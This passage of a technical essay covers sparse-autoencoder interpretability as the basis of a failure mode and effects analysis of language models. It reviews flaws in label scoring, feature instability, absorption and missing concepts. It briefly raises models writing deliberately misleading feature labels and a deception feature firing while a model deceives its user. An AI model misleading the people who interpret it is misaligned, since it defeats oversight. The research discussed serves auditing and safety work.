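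| Label picks them out | 90 | 49,995 |

Of the 50,085 passages that the label picks out, 90 are real, or about 0.2%. In general, if p is the share of passages where the feature is active, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the share of real ones among those picked out is:

precision = s·p / [s·p + f·(1 − p)]

The false-positive rate in this example would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009% for half of the selected passages to be true positives. A test set with 100 inactive passages is too small to measure a rate that low. Even if the scorer made no mistakes on those 100, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

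Changing the statistic helps only if the calculation includes the feature's real frequency. This label's F1 is 0.92 on a set with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, but 0.004 at the feature's natural frequency. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* gives frequency-adjusted F1 scores for this reason. AUROC has the same weakness as balanced accuracy, because neither depends on how common the active passages are.

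When someone already knows that a feature is active in a passage, a label with 90% sensitivity is a fair guide to why. But an analyst who expects the feature to be active wherever the label fits will nearly always be wrong. Identifying failure modes such as "inactive when it should be active" relies on that expectation, so a label with a balanced accuracy of 0.925 could fill the failure mode column with false entries.

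### Harder inactive passages

Testing a label on random passages where its feature is inactive rarely reveals that the label is too broad, like the one that mentioned only "stop". Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate features with similar directions but not the feature being scored. They cite work in which a significant share of labels did not distinguish between such features.

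Two worksheet rows with the same label look like duplicates even when their features do different things. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a score for this problem. For each feature, the method finds neighbouring features that are active on much the same text. A judge model then compares pairs of passages, one from the feature and one from a neighbour, and the score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the feature's own passage as the better match for the label. A simpler correction, which needs no further model calls, divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label. If ten features share a label with a detection score of 0.9, each one's adjusted score is 0.09. That is a harsh penalty, but a team could use the adjusted scores to find the groups that need better labels.

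*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings 19 evaluation methods into one framework and proposes two sanity tests, which check that a score falls when a label covers too little or too much. Several common scoring practices fail, including measuring AUC alone, testing only on strongly active passages, and mixing the most active passages with random ones, which is the standard set-up for simulation.

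*FADE* (2025) combines four measures so that a bad result also indicates what went wrong. Clarity is high if text that a model writes from the label activates the feature more strongly than random passages do. Responsiveness and purity use natural text that a model has rated 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matches the label, excluding the doubtful passages rated 1 (*Semantic Regexes*, 2025). Responsiveness is high if the feature reacts to matching text, and purity is high if it reacts to little else. Faithfulness concerns the feature's effect on what the model being analyzed writes. A label with high clarity and low purity would describe one thing that activates the feature but omit others, which a single score would not reveal. *FADE* reports that methods relying on one measure, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

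### High scores without the label

All of these scores rest on the assumption that a scorer needs the label to do well. Chen (2026) tested this assumption in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* and found that simple rules could get most answers right from the way the test examples were built.

The main test used fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of a GPT-2 small dictionary. There were 1,001 scoring runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, each with 20 active examples and five inactive ones. The software had cut each active example to a 17-token window around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak was on the middle token in 91.3% of them. The marks therefore almost always included the middle token in active examples and almost never did in inactive ones.

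Chen's rule was to answer "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had the label. A second rule used only the number of marks, because inactive examples had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969.

Chen found similar cues in other test data, though not always the same ones:

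| Test data | Rule that ignores the label | Rule | Language model with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, fuzzing | Middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, fuzzing | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fuzzing (12 features) | Middle token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fuzzing (12 features) | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Examples built with Paulo and colleagues' current software, fuzzing | One fixed token has no mark | 0.978 | Not tested |
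| GPT-2 XL neurons, simulation (correlation) | Passage is among the first five in the file | 0.227 | 0.160 |

In the last row, OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most active passages first. GPT-4 didn't see that order when it made its predictions, so the result shows only what can be inferred from the files, not that GPT-4 used this information. Chen also noticed that Paulo and colleagues' current software picks the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same random seed, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. Detection uses unmarked passages, so the marking cues can't inflate its scores, but this overlap could.

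The headline figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens had marks. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks on inactive examples. If those positions were random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear (it did better on 523 of the 1,001 runs). The rule based on the number of marks is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on their positions.

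It is also unclear whether the scorers used these cues. The middle-token cue pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 cases for each of three scorers, and the language models mostly answered those correctly anyway. However, their accuracy was somewhat higher where the mark-counting rule was more accurate, so Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks.

The study also does not show that the cues put features in the wrong order. Chen had a commercial model called Jev run the simulation test for 49 features, on the stored examples and on natural text cut at random points. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored examples to 0.331 on the natural text, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.732. Under the rule Chen set in advance, harm to the ranking was "not shown". The comparison covers one scorer and one dictionary, and the two sets of text also differed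 in length and in their mix of active and inactive passages. It suggests that a rough ordering of labels is safer for a worksheet than a cut-off such as "accept labels above 0.8".

Chen's remedy is to report each score beside two others from the same test examples: the best score from any label-free rule, and the scorer's result with the labels shuffled among features. A score is evidence for the label only if it beats the label-free rules and falls to their level or below when the labels are shuffled. On the natural text, Jev's score of 0.331 passed. It fell to 0.013 with shuffled labels, and using the best single position for every feature scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194, compared with 0.019 for shuffled labels, so a small open model can also use labels on this kind of data.

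Better test examples would remove the cues at the source. For a rule that uses only the marks, Chen gives this upper limit:

BA ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of marks differs between active and inactive examples. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. If the software copied its marking patterns from active to inactive examples, TV would be 0 and no rule based only on the marks could beat guessing. Chen derived this fix but didn't build a test set with it.

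The study is a recent single-author preprint, and most of its fuzzing evidence comes from one small, old model. Its standard is still easy to adopt, because shuffling the labels takes one more scoring run and the label-free rules take almost no extra work.

### Models that have learned nothing

A label can also be accurate without giving the reviewer any information about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. The random copies can't write sensible text. Heap and colleagues labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

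For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models, which fits earlier work where the scores did separate trained from random one-layer models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the model's input with random noise that differed each time a word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the random models keep simple patterns that are already in the text. Many of the random models' features are active on only one word or a few, so their labels are easy to write and score well. In the trained models, features in later layers are active on a wider variety of words, but the fuzzing scores didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores alone don't prove that dictionaries of trained models capture more than those of random ones, though they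 don't claim that the trained models' dictionaries capture nothing more.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but fixed either the autoencoder's feature directions or its activation patterns at random values. These partly random autoencoders still reached an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

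Some random baselines score lower. Paulo and colleagues tested an autoencoder with random directions and no training, and its labels had a median detection score of 0.54, compared with 0.74 for a trained dictionary and 0.51 for labels assigned at random. The scores can therefore distinguish a dictionary with patterns from one without, but they are much worse at showing whether the patterns come from the model's training.

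A practical way to check a single row is to count the different words on which its feature is active. A feature that responds to only one word may have a perfect label, but a worksheet full of such features would be more like a list of words than a list of the model's parts.

### The same feature scored again

If a score is a property of the feature and its label, it should stay about the same when the team repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this on dictionaries for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one setting at a time: the text source, the random draw of active examples, the explainer, or the wording of the label. They then measured how far each feature kept its place, using the intraclass correlation:

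ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within the same feature)

A value near 1 means that the scores reflect stable differences between features, and van der Ben and colleagues treat anything below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no stable difference to find. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second:

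| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text source | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, but it still changed a great deal with a new draw of examples from the same text. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten or twenty best features in one draw overlapped with the best in another about as much as chance would predict. Averages hid these changes, as on Pythia, where the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text sources while individual features' scores rose and fell.

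The settings also affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia, the sampling of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the autoencoder's architecture for less than 7%. A slightly higher average score in a paper that used different settings therefore isn't a sound reason for a team to choose one dictionary over another.

Some of the change between text sources may be real, because a feature for program code will look different on Wikipedia. That doesn't explain the inconsistent results between the Pile and C4, which are both general text collections. The ICC can also be low when the features in a sample hardly differ in quality. The study used one scorer, one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition, and van der Ben and colleagues don't claim that the results hold for all scorers or layers.

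The fuzzing results are hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' comparison, in which fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. The two studies used different models, scorers and examples, so both results may be correct for their own set-ups. A reviewer should give more weight to the stability result, because each worksheet row depends on the score of one feature. Larger test sets should reduce the noise in that score. For a label with a true accuracy of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.10 with 20 test passages and 0.03 with 200.

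### When models write and grade the labels

In most of this work, language models write and score the labels, and sometimes the same model does both. *DECODE* (2026) notes that a model may favour its own labels, but argues that classification reduces this risk. The argument is reasonable because, in detection, the scorer predicts whether a feature is active rather than rating the label's quality, and the recorded activation shows whether the prediction is right.

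However, a label can score well in classification even if a person would take it to mean something else. This happens when the explainer uses a phrase such as "formal linking verbs" for a particular set of cases and the scorer applies it to the same cases. Scores also depend on the scorer's ability, so a low score may reflect a weak scorer rather than a bad label. With the same labels, Paulo and colleagues got a median detection score of 0.74 from Llama 3.1 70B and 0.70 from the 8B version.

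*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids self-preference and the overlap that Chen found. Two models from different companies, Qwen and Mistral, each write labels and test the other's, with separate articles for writing and testing. The test also includes passages on which the labelled feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Two models with similar training data could still share a misreading, which only a test with people would reveal. Models could also write misleading labels deliberately, and agreement between models would be weak protection against that.

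### What to demand of a score

A reviewer should accept a score as evidence for a row only if it comes with enough information to judge it. The following record would fit in a note attached to the row:

| Information with the score | When to reject the score or test again |
|---|---|
| Name of the score, formula, scorer, text source and number of test passages | The formula is missing, or there are only a few dozen passages |
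| Source of the test passages | Any of them were among the explainer's examples |
| Sensitivity and false-positive rate, given separately, with the feature's frequency in ordinary text | The team wants to predict activity from the label, and the expected precision is low |
| Results on similar but inactive passages, including some from features with the same label | The inactive passages were all random |
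| Best label-free rule and shuffled labels on the same passages | The rule does as well as the scorer, or shuffling barely lowers the score |
| Scores from at least three independent draws of passages | The label passes the cut-off in some draws and fails in others |
| Explainer and scorer from different model families | One model did both jobs and no person has checked the label |
| Number of different words that activate the feature | The label suggests a concept, but a single word accounts for the activity |

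Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeated draws but don't specify how many, so the number is a judgment call. For rows that could turn out to be severe, a person should also take the two-text test from *SAEExplainer*, using about a dozen pairs for that feature.

A score that meets these conditions supports only the function entry, which describes what the feature responds to. None of the five scores tests the entries in the effect columns. If the score doesn't meet the conditions, the reviewer should change the function entry to "not determined" and keep the row, as they would for a silent feature.

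## Finding features that do not stand for one thing

A feature can have a label with a good score and still not be a single, separable item. Some features respond to several unrelated things, or to nothing a person can name, and these make up a dictionary's polysemantic residue. Others have a recognisable subject but miss some of its cases or share them with another feature. Each defect causes a different error in the worksheet, and researchers can test for most of them without labels.

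### Features with no single subject

Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "bank" in texts about both money and rivers. A single worksheet row for this feature would be false. An analyst who read only the financial examples would describe half of what the feature responds to, and might record every activation on a riverbank as a failure. Switching the feature off to find its effect would disrupt how the model handles both subjects.

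Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, use intruder detection to test whether a feature stands for one thing. A judge reads five 32-token passages. The feature is active in four and inactive in the fifth, the intruder, which comes from text that activates other features. The judge has to pick the intruder, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

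The two researchers judged 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They picked the intruder 65% of the time on average. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the features, but less than 30% for one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features in much the same order (a Spearman correlation of 0.85), so a team could have a model judge the whole dictionary and pass the low-scoring features to people. The judge can't be too weak, though, because Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27%.

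The software marks the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. The random marks could look out of place and reveal the intruder, much like the cues that Chen found in fuzzing data. A team that adopts the test should check whether the scores stay similar without the marks.

Intruder detection can also show whether a feature is coherent only at high strength. When the feature's activations are ranked by strength, the four active passages in each question all come from the same tenth. Human accuracy rose to 78% for the strongest activations, and accuracy was up to 20% higher in the strongest tenth than in the weakest. Accuracy on the most coherent features stayed above 75% even in the weakest tenths, so weak activations aren't always noise. But if a label works only for strong examples, as the food and leftovers label did, the function entry should state the strength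 above which the label holds.

In a variant of the test, the feature is active in all five passages, but at a different strength in one of them. If a feature only switched on for one subject, its weak and strong passages would look alike and the judge would have to guess. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak passage among the strongest ones 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't both be on-off switches and stand for one thing.

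### Splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how features divide up a concept that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter from the model's activations. They then looked for dictionary features that also identified the first letter.

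For the letter L, one dictionary had two such features, one active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on those that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since both features are easy to identify. But the explainer could label both as "tokens starting with L". Their worksheet rows would then look like duplicates, and an analyst who tested the lowercase feature on "LIFT" would wrongly record a failure, because the other feature covers tokens with a capital "L".

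One way to detect splitting is to train a classifier on the best single feature and then add another. If the F1 score rises by more than 0.03, the added feature probably covers part of the same concept. This requires labelled examples of the concept. An easier check is to measure how similar each feature's direction is to its nearest neighbour's, which *Tree SAE* (2026) does to compare whole dictionaries. High similarity suggests that several features represent the same information.

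### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible defect they call absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a more general one. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most of these tokens but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead.

Absorption follows from the way autoencoders are trained. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions, each of length 1 and at right angles, and that both have a strength of 1 on the token "short". The autoencoder could use one feature for each, at a sparsity cost of:

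λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

Or it could use a single feature whose direction is the sum of the two. That direction has length √2, so the cost is:

λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

The single feature gives the same reconstruction with fewer active features. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the S direction, and an S feature that stays inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues proved that this absorption lowers the training loss whenever one concept always implies another, and reproduced it with artificial data. The autoencoder recovered four independent features perfectly. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the general feature stopped responding in exactly the cases where the specific one was active.

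They also checked that the "short" feature in Gemma supplied the first-letter information that the main S feature did not. The similarity between its direction and the probe's was only about a fifth of the main S feature's, but it was about five times as strong on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. Once they removed the S part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

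Absorption creates a worksheet row with hidden exceptions. Examples of text that activates the feature can't show them, because the feature is inactive on every exception. An analyst who found one might record it as a failure of the model, but the fault is in the dictionary, since Gemma can correctly identify "short" as starting with S. The fault would still matter if someone used the feature as a monitor. For example, a feature for dangerous chemistry could be inactive on one poison because that poison had its own feature.

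Absorption appeared in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of open ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They measured it as the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of tokens the probe gets right. This probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes their place. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token.

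### Features that miss similar text

The first-letter test needs the right answer for every token, which nobody has for most concepts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test for missed cases without labels or known answers. They collect 15 short passages that activate a feature and have GPT-4.1-mini write 10 new ones like them. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate the feature.

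In early trials, adding an automatic label to the writer model's input made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues attribute this to labels that were too general or imprecise. Leaving the label out also makes a low score easier to interpret, since a bad label can't have caused it.

The main test used a dictionary of about a million features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, the usual standard, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the text that resembled their own examples. Twenty-three of these had a sensitivity of 0.2 or lower.

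Poor imitations could also explain a low score, so people compared 62 of the failed passages with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from text that activates the feature, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. They rated only one failed passage "unrelated".

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. It fell as dictionary size increased in all seven types of autoencoder that Tian and colleagues tested. These averages cover only features that were common enough to supply 15 passages and stayed active when the passages were shortened. These criteria excluded 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the largest. Rare features and those that need a long context are still untested, and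 they may include some of the most important ones for safety.

### Different seeds

An autoencoder starts training from random values set by a number called the seed. If a dictionary were a parts list of the model, changing the seed should change only the order of the parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if the pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both the reading and writing sides.

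Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. The overlap grew with longer training and shrank as the dictionaries got larger.

Shared features had better labels on average, but some unshared features were also clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest counterpart in the other dictionary was active on short fragments inside longer words, often in other languages. Two teams that analysed the same model with different seeds could therefore write different worksheets, each with good rows that the other lacked.

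Published dictionaries may agree because they started from the same seed, so their agreement isn't always evidence of stability. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope collection shared a seed.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports more reassuring results from 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs, under a somewhat looser matching rule. Most features reappeared either in nearly all of the other runs or in almost none. The features that almost never reappeared were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and usually responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

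GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether a feature was stable, using only its label. A team with only one dictionary could use such judgments as a rough warning, although the result comes from one small model.

The unstable features of different runs also covered much the same region of activation space, so each run may be dividing it differently. The region could in principle replace the individual features as a worksheet item, but it took up about 60% of the space's dimensions, which is far too much for a single row.

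### Important features and dominant directions

Stability matters most for features with large effects, because reviewers will read their rows first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when each was switched off. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

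The cause was a few extremely large values inside the model, which put most of the variation in its activations along one direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from a single feature, or from several that each point partly along it, with their other components cancelling out. The set of features varies between runs. Switching off one feature in a set of several breaks the cancellation, which harms the output even if that feature doesn't represent anything in particular.

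This is a serious problem for an FMEA, which normally examines one failure at a time. The intervention would show a large effect and the explainer would supply a label, but the row would describe an artifact of training. One fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a counterpart from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Teams that can't retrain can leave features aligned with that direction out of the ranking. The two Gemma 2 models in the study didn't have the problem. Even with the fix, only 44–68% of all features had a counterpart, so the fix makes the ranking more reliable but doesn't stabilise the full list.

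More generally, features can affect each other whenever their directions overlap. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue that the overlap matters only to the extent that both features are active together. Their measure for features i and j is:

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ · πᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ

Here ρ is the similarity of the two directions, π is how often both features are active on the same token, and M is the average product of their strengths when both are active. Two features with similar directions that are never active together have an interference of zero. The measure could help an analyst choose which pairs to switch off together. But it describes how the features combine in the reconstruction, so a high value doesn't show that the pair affects the model's behaviour. The record should also list the three factors separately, because a rare but strong interaction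 can have the same interference as a frequent weak one.

### Different dictionary sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary is a more detailed version of a smaller one by adding features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Features that improved the reconstruction held information the smaller dictionary lacked, while those that made the reconstruction worse held information it already covered.

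Both cases occurred. A GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but a dictionary half its size had no similar feature. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction was always worse, and the gap was wider on text where the "make sure" feature was active. Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the smaller one.

Other features in the larger dictionaries combined concepts that the smaller ones represented separately. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination. This is sparser because a blue square activates one feature instead of two. But a worksheet based on the nine features would have no row for "blue", so a fault in how the model handles blue would be spread over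 three rows.

To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. This autoencoder split each feature into about four parts on average. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, included parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A model that saw only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions.

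No dictionary size is therefore best in every respect. A small dictionary leaves out some concepts, while a large one has more absorption, lower sensitivity, more combined concepts and less overlap between seeds. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task. For an FMEA, a team could start with a smaller dictionary and use a larger one for subjects where a failure would be severe.

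### What has no row

Even a perfect analysis of every feature would miss whatever the dictionary doesn't contain. Reconstruction error gives a rough idea of how much is missing. In the GPT-2 experiments by Leask and colleagues, making the dictionary 128 times larger, from 768 features to 98,304, reduced the average error by only 58%, from 2.72 to 1.14.

The usual way of reporting the error can hide how much is missing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the model's activations, which suggests that almost nothing was missing. But nearly all of that variance lay along the one dominant direction, and the dictionary left 33% of the rest unexplained. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share of the rest is larger than the reported figure by a factor of about:

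1 / (1 − w)

For this model, the factor was about 890. A worksheet should therefore give the error both with and without the dominant direction.

A small error can still affect behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with cross-layer transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that replaces the computation in a model's MLP blocks. When the replacement ran without correction for its errors, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only about 50% of prompts. The model was small, and the result doesn't carry over directly to sparse autoencoders, but it shows that a list of features can fall far short of a full account of a model.

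Missing concepts are harder to find than reconstruction error because nothing in the dictionary shows that they are missing. Unlike a silent feature, a missing concept has no number or direction to record. According to Leask and colleagues, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that a larger dictionary had features for certain chemical elements that a smaller one didn't represent. A worksheet based on the smaller dictionary would have had no rows for those elements, even though the model was the same.

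The only way to find such gaps is to start from a list of concepts that should be there. An analyst could collect text about each hazard that matters for the intended use and train a linear probe for it. If the probe works and no feature or small group of features does as well, the worksheet is missing a row. In the first-letter experiments, none of the autoencoders matched the probes, so some gaps are likely even for simple concepts. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable when the concept is known in advance. This approach amounts to a functional analysis, so it can't reveal hazards nobody has thought of.

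### Recording the defects

These defects call for different corrections:

| Error in the worksheet | Evidence of it | What to enter |
|---|---|---|
| One row for unrelated things | Low intruder-detection score | A separate function for each subject under the same feature number, or "not determined" |
| Row valid only at high strength | Intruder detection gets worse for weaker activations | The range of strengths that the function covers |
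| Duplicate or overlapping rows | Similar directions, or a classifier that improves with a second feature | A link between the rows, and an intervention on the features together |
| Hidden exceptions | Low sensitivity, or a probe that works where the feature is inactive | The known exceptions, marked as faults of the dictionary unless the model's output is also wrong |
| Row that may disappear after retraining | No counterpart in dictionaries from other seeds | The number of seeds tested and the number with a counterpart |
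| Missing row | A probe that works without a matching feature, or high reconstruction error on relevant text | A row for the probe, or an entry in the list of excluded items |

### Better dictionaries and imperfect lists

Some of these defects may be temporary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a way to make dictionaries more stable by pooling features from several seeds, removing near-duplicates and keeping those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But this selection would drop rare features, such as the one for Supreme Court citations, if they didn't recur across seeds, and an FMEA can't assume that rare features are unimportant.

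Improving one property can also make another worse. Older autoencoders that use ReLU and penalise total strength are much more stable across seeds than most newer designs. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 95% to 100% of their 50 most important features had a counterpart in another run. Yet Tian and colleagues found that these autoencoders had consistently low sensitivity, and the lowest of any type on Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to avoid some of the problems of large dictionaries, but they also lost sensitivity as they grew. Chanin and colleagues doubt that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity can solve absorption. *Tree SAE* instead builds the relation between general and specific features into the autoencoder.

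A more radical option is to change the language model. Barez and colleagues describe work that trains the model and its autoencoder together and keeps the feature directions nearly at right angles, so that each activation has only one description in terms of features. This would give an FMEA a much better parts list, but the list would apply only to the altered model, so it would be of little use unless the developer was willing to deploy that model.

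The other reply is that a list doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. A list that isn't unique can work in an FMEA, since the hardware and functional approaches already give two valid worksheets for the same machine.

Missing rows and hidden exceptions are harder to excuse because readers expect an FMEA to cover the whole system. A feature-based list is easier to defend as a source of leads than as a complete record of failures. A failure that an analyst finds through an unstable feature and confirms in the model's replies is still real if the feature disappears in the next training run. But the model may also have failures that no row mentions.

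## Writing the failure mode and effect columns

Even an accurate label fills only the function column. The analyst still has to work out what would count as a failure of the feature and what effects it would have. Templeton and colleagues treat a feature's meaning and its influence as separate claims. For each feature they examine closely, they test whether the relevant concept is reliably present when the feature is active, which they call specificity, and then whether changing the feature's strength changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way.

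A feature's specificity supports the function entry, and its influence on behaviour supports the effect columns. The analyst cannot get a failure mode from either, because both describe what the feature does, while a failure is a departure from what it should do.

### Four candidate failure modes

A feature's only output is its strength on a token, so the 1980 standard's checklist of typical failures reduces to three. The feature can be inactive when it should be active, active when it should be inactive, or active at the wrong strength. A fourth failure is possible in language models, where the feature is active exactly when it should be but the model uses it harmfully.

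As before, let fᵢ(x) be the strength of feature i on a token, and let fᵢ*(x) be the strength it should have. Every entry in the failure mode column depends on fᵢ*, which no one has specified.

| Candidate failure mode | Condition | Where a specification could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive when it should be active | fᵢ = 0 and fᵢ* > 0 | Text that people have marked as containing the concept |
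| Active when it should be inactive | fᵢ > 0 and fᵢ* = 0 | Similar text without the concept, and a ruling on borderline cases |
| Wrong strength | Both above 0 but too far apart | Only comparisons between texts that should count as equal |
| Rightly active, harmful use | fᵢ = fᵢ*, but the reply does harm | Rules for the model's replies |

To identify wrongly inactive features, the analyst can use a specification from outside the model of when each feature should be active. In the first-letter experiments, this was the word's spelling. For a feature that represents security flaws, experts could mark the flaws in a collection of programs. Because of absorption, a feature can be inactive even when the model replies correctly, so the analyst should check that the reply is also wrong before recording a failure of the model.

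To judge whether a feature is wrongly active, the analyst must decide what its function is as well as collect data, as with the scam feature that also responds to advice against scams. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet's features for security vulnerabilities respond both to vulnerable code and to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities. Activity on a lecture about secure programming is correct if the function is to recognise the subject, but a false alarm if it is to flag insecure code.

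The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, but the weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. Someone also has to decide whether a weak response to the Brooklyn Bridge is an error or part of the feature's function.

A correct strength is even harder to specify, because the scale of a feature's strength comes from training and has no independent meaning. There is no equivalent of the tolerance that an engineering drawing gives for a part. An analyst could require consistency instead. Many of the features that Templeton and colleagues found respond to the same concept in several languages, so a feature for a dangerous chemical should probably have a similar strength on a sentence and its translation. A large gap would be a candidate failure, although it wouldn't show which strength was wrong.

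For harmful use, the specification concerns the model's replies, not its features. Templeton and colleagues caution against inferring too much from the mere existence of worrying features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and lying are different things. A deception feature could rightly be active while the model summarises a crime novel, warns someone about a scam, or deceives its user. Only the last is a failure, but the feature's activity looks the same in all three.

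A strict FMEA doesn't count harmful use as a component failure. Salay and colleagues found a similar gap in the road-vehicle standard, which limits hazards to harm from malfunctioning behaviour. In their example, a driver overestimates an automated steering function and stops watching the road, so someone could be hurt even though nothing has malfunctioned. They recommend widening the standard's definition of a hazard, and a worksheet of features needs the same change to cover misuse.

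### One failure mode or several

Salay and colleagues would probably object that this scheme splits what they regard as a single failure mode, an incorrect output for some input. A neural network can have faults that ordinary software doesn't, for example in its topology, learning algorithm or training set, but they argue that such faults can only raise the error rate.

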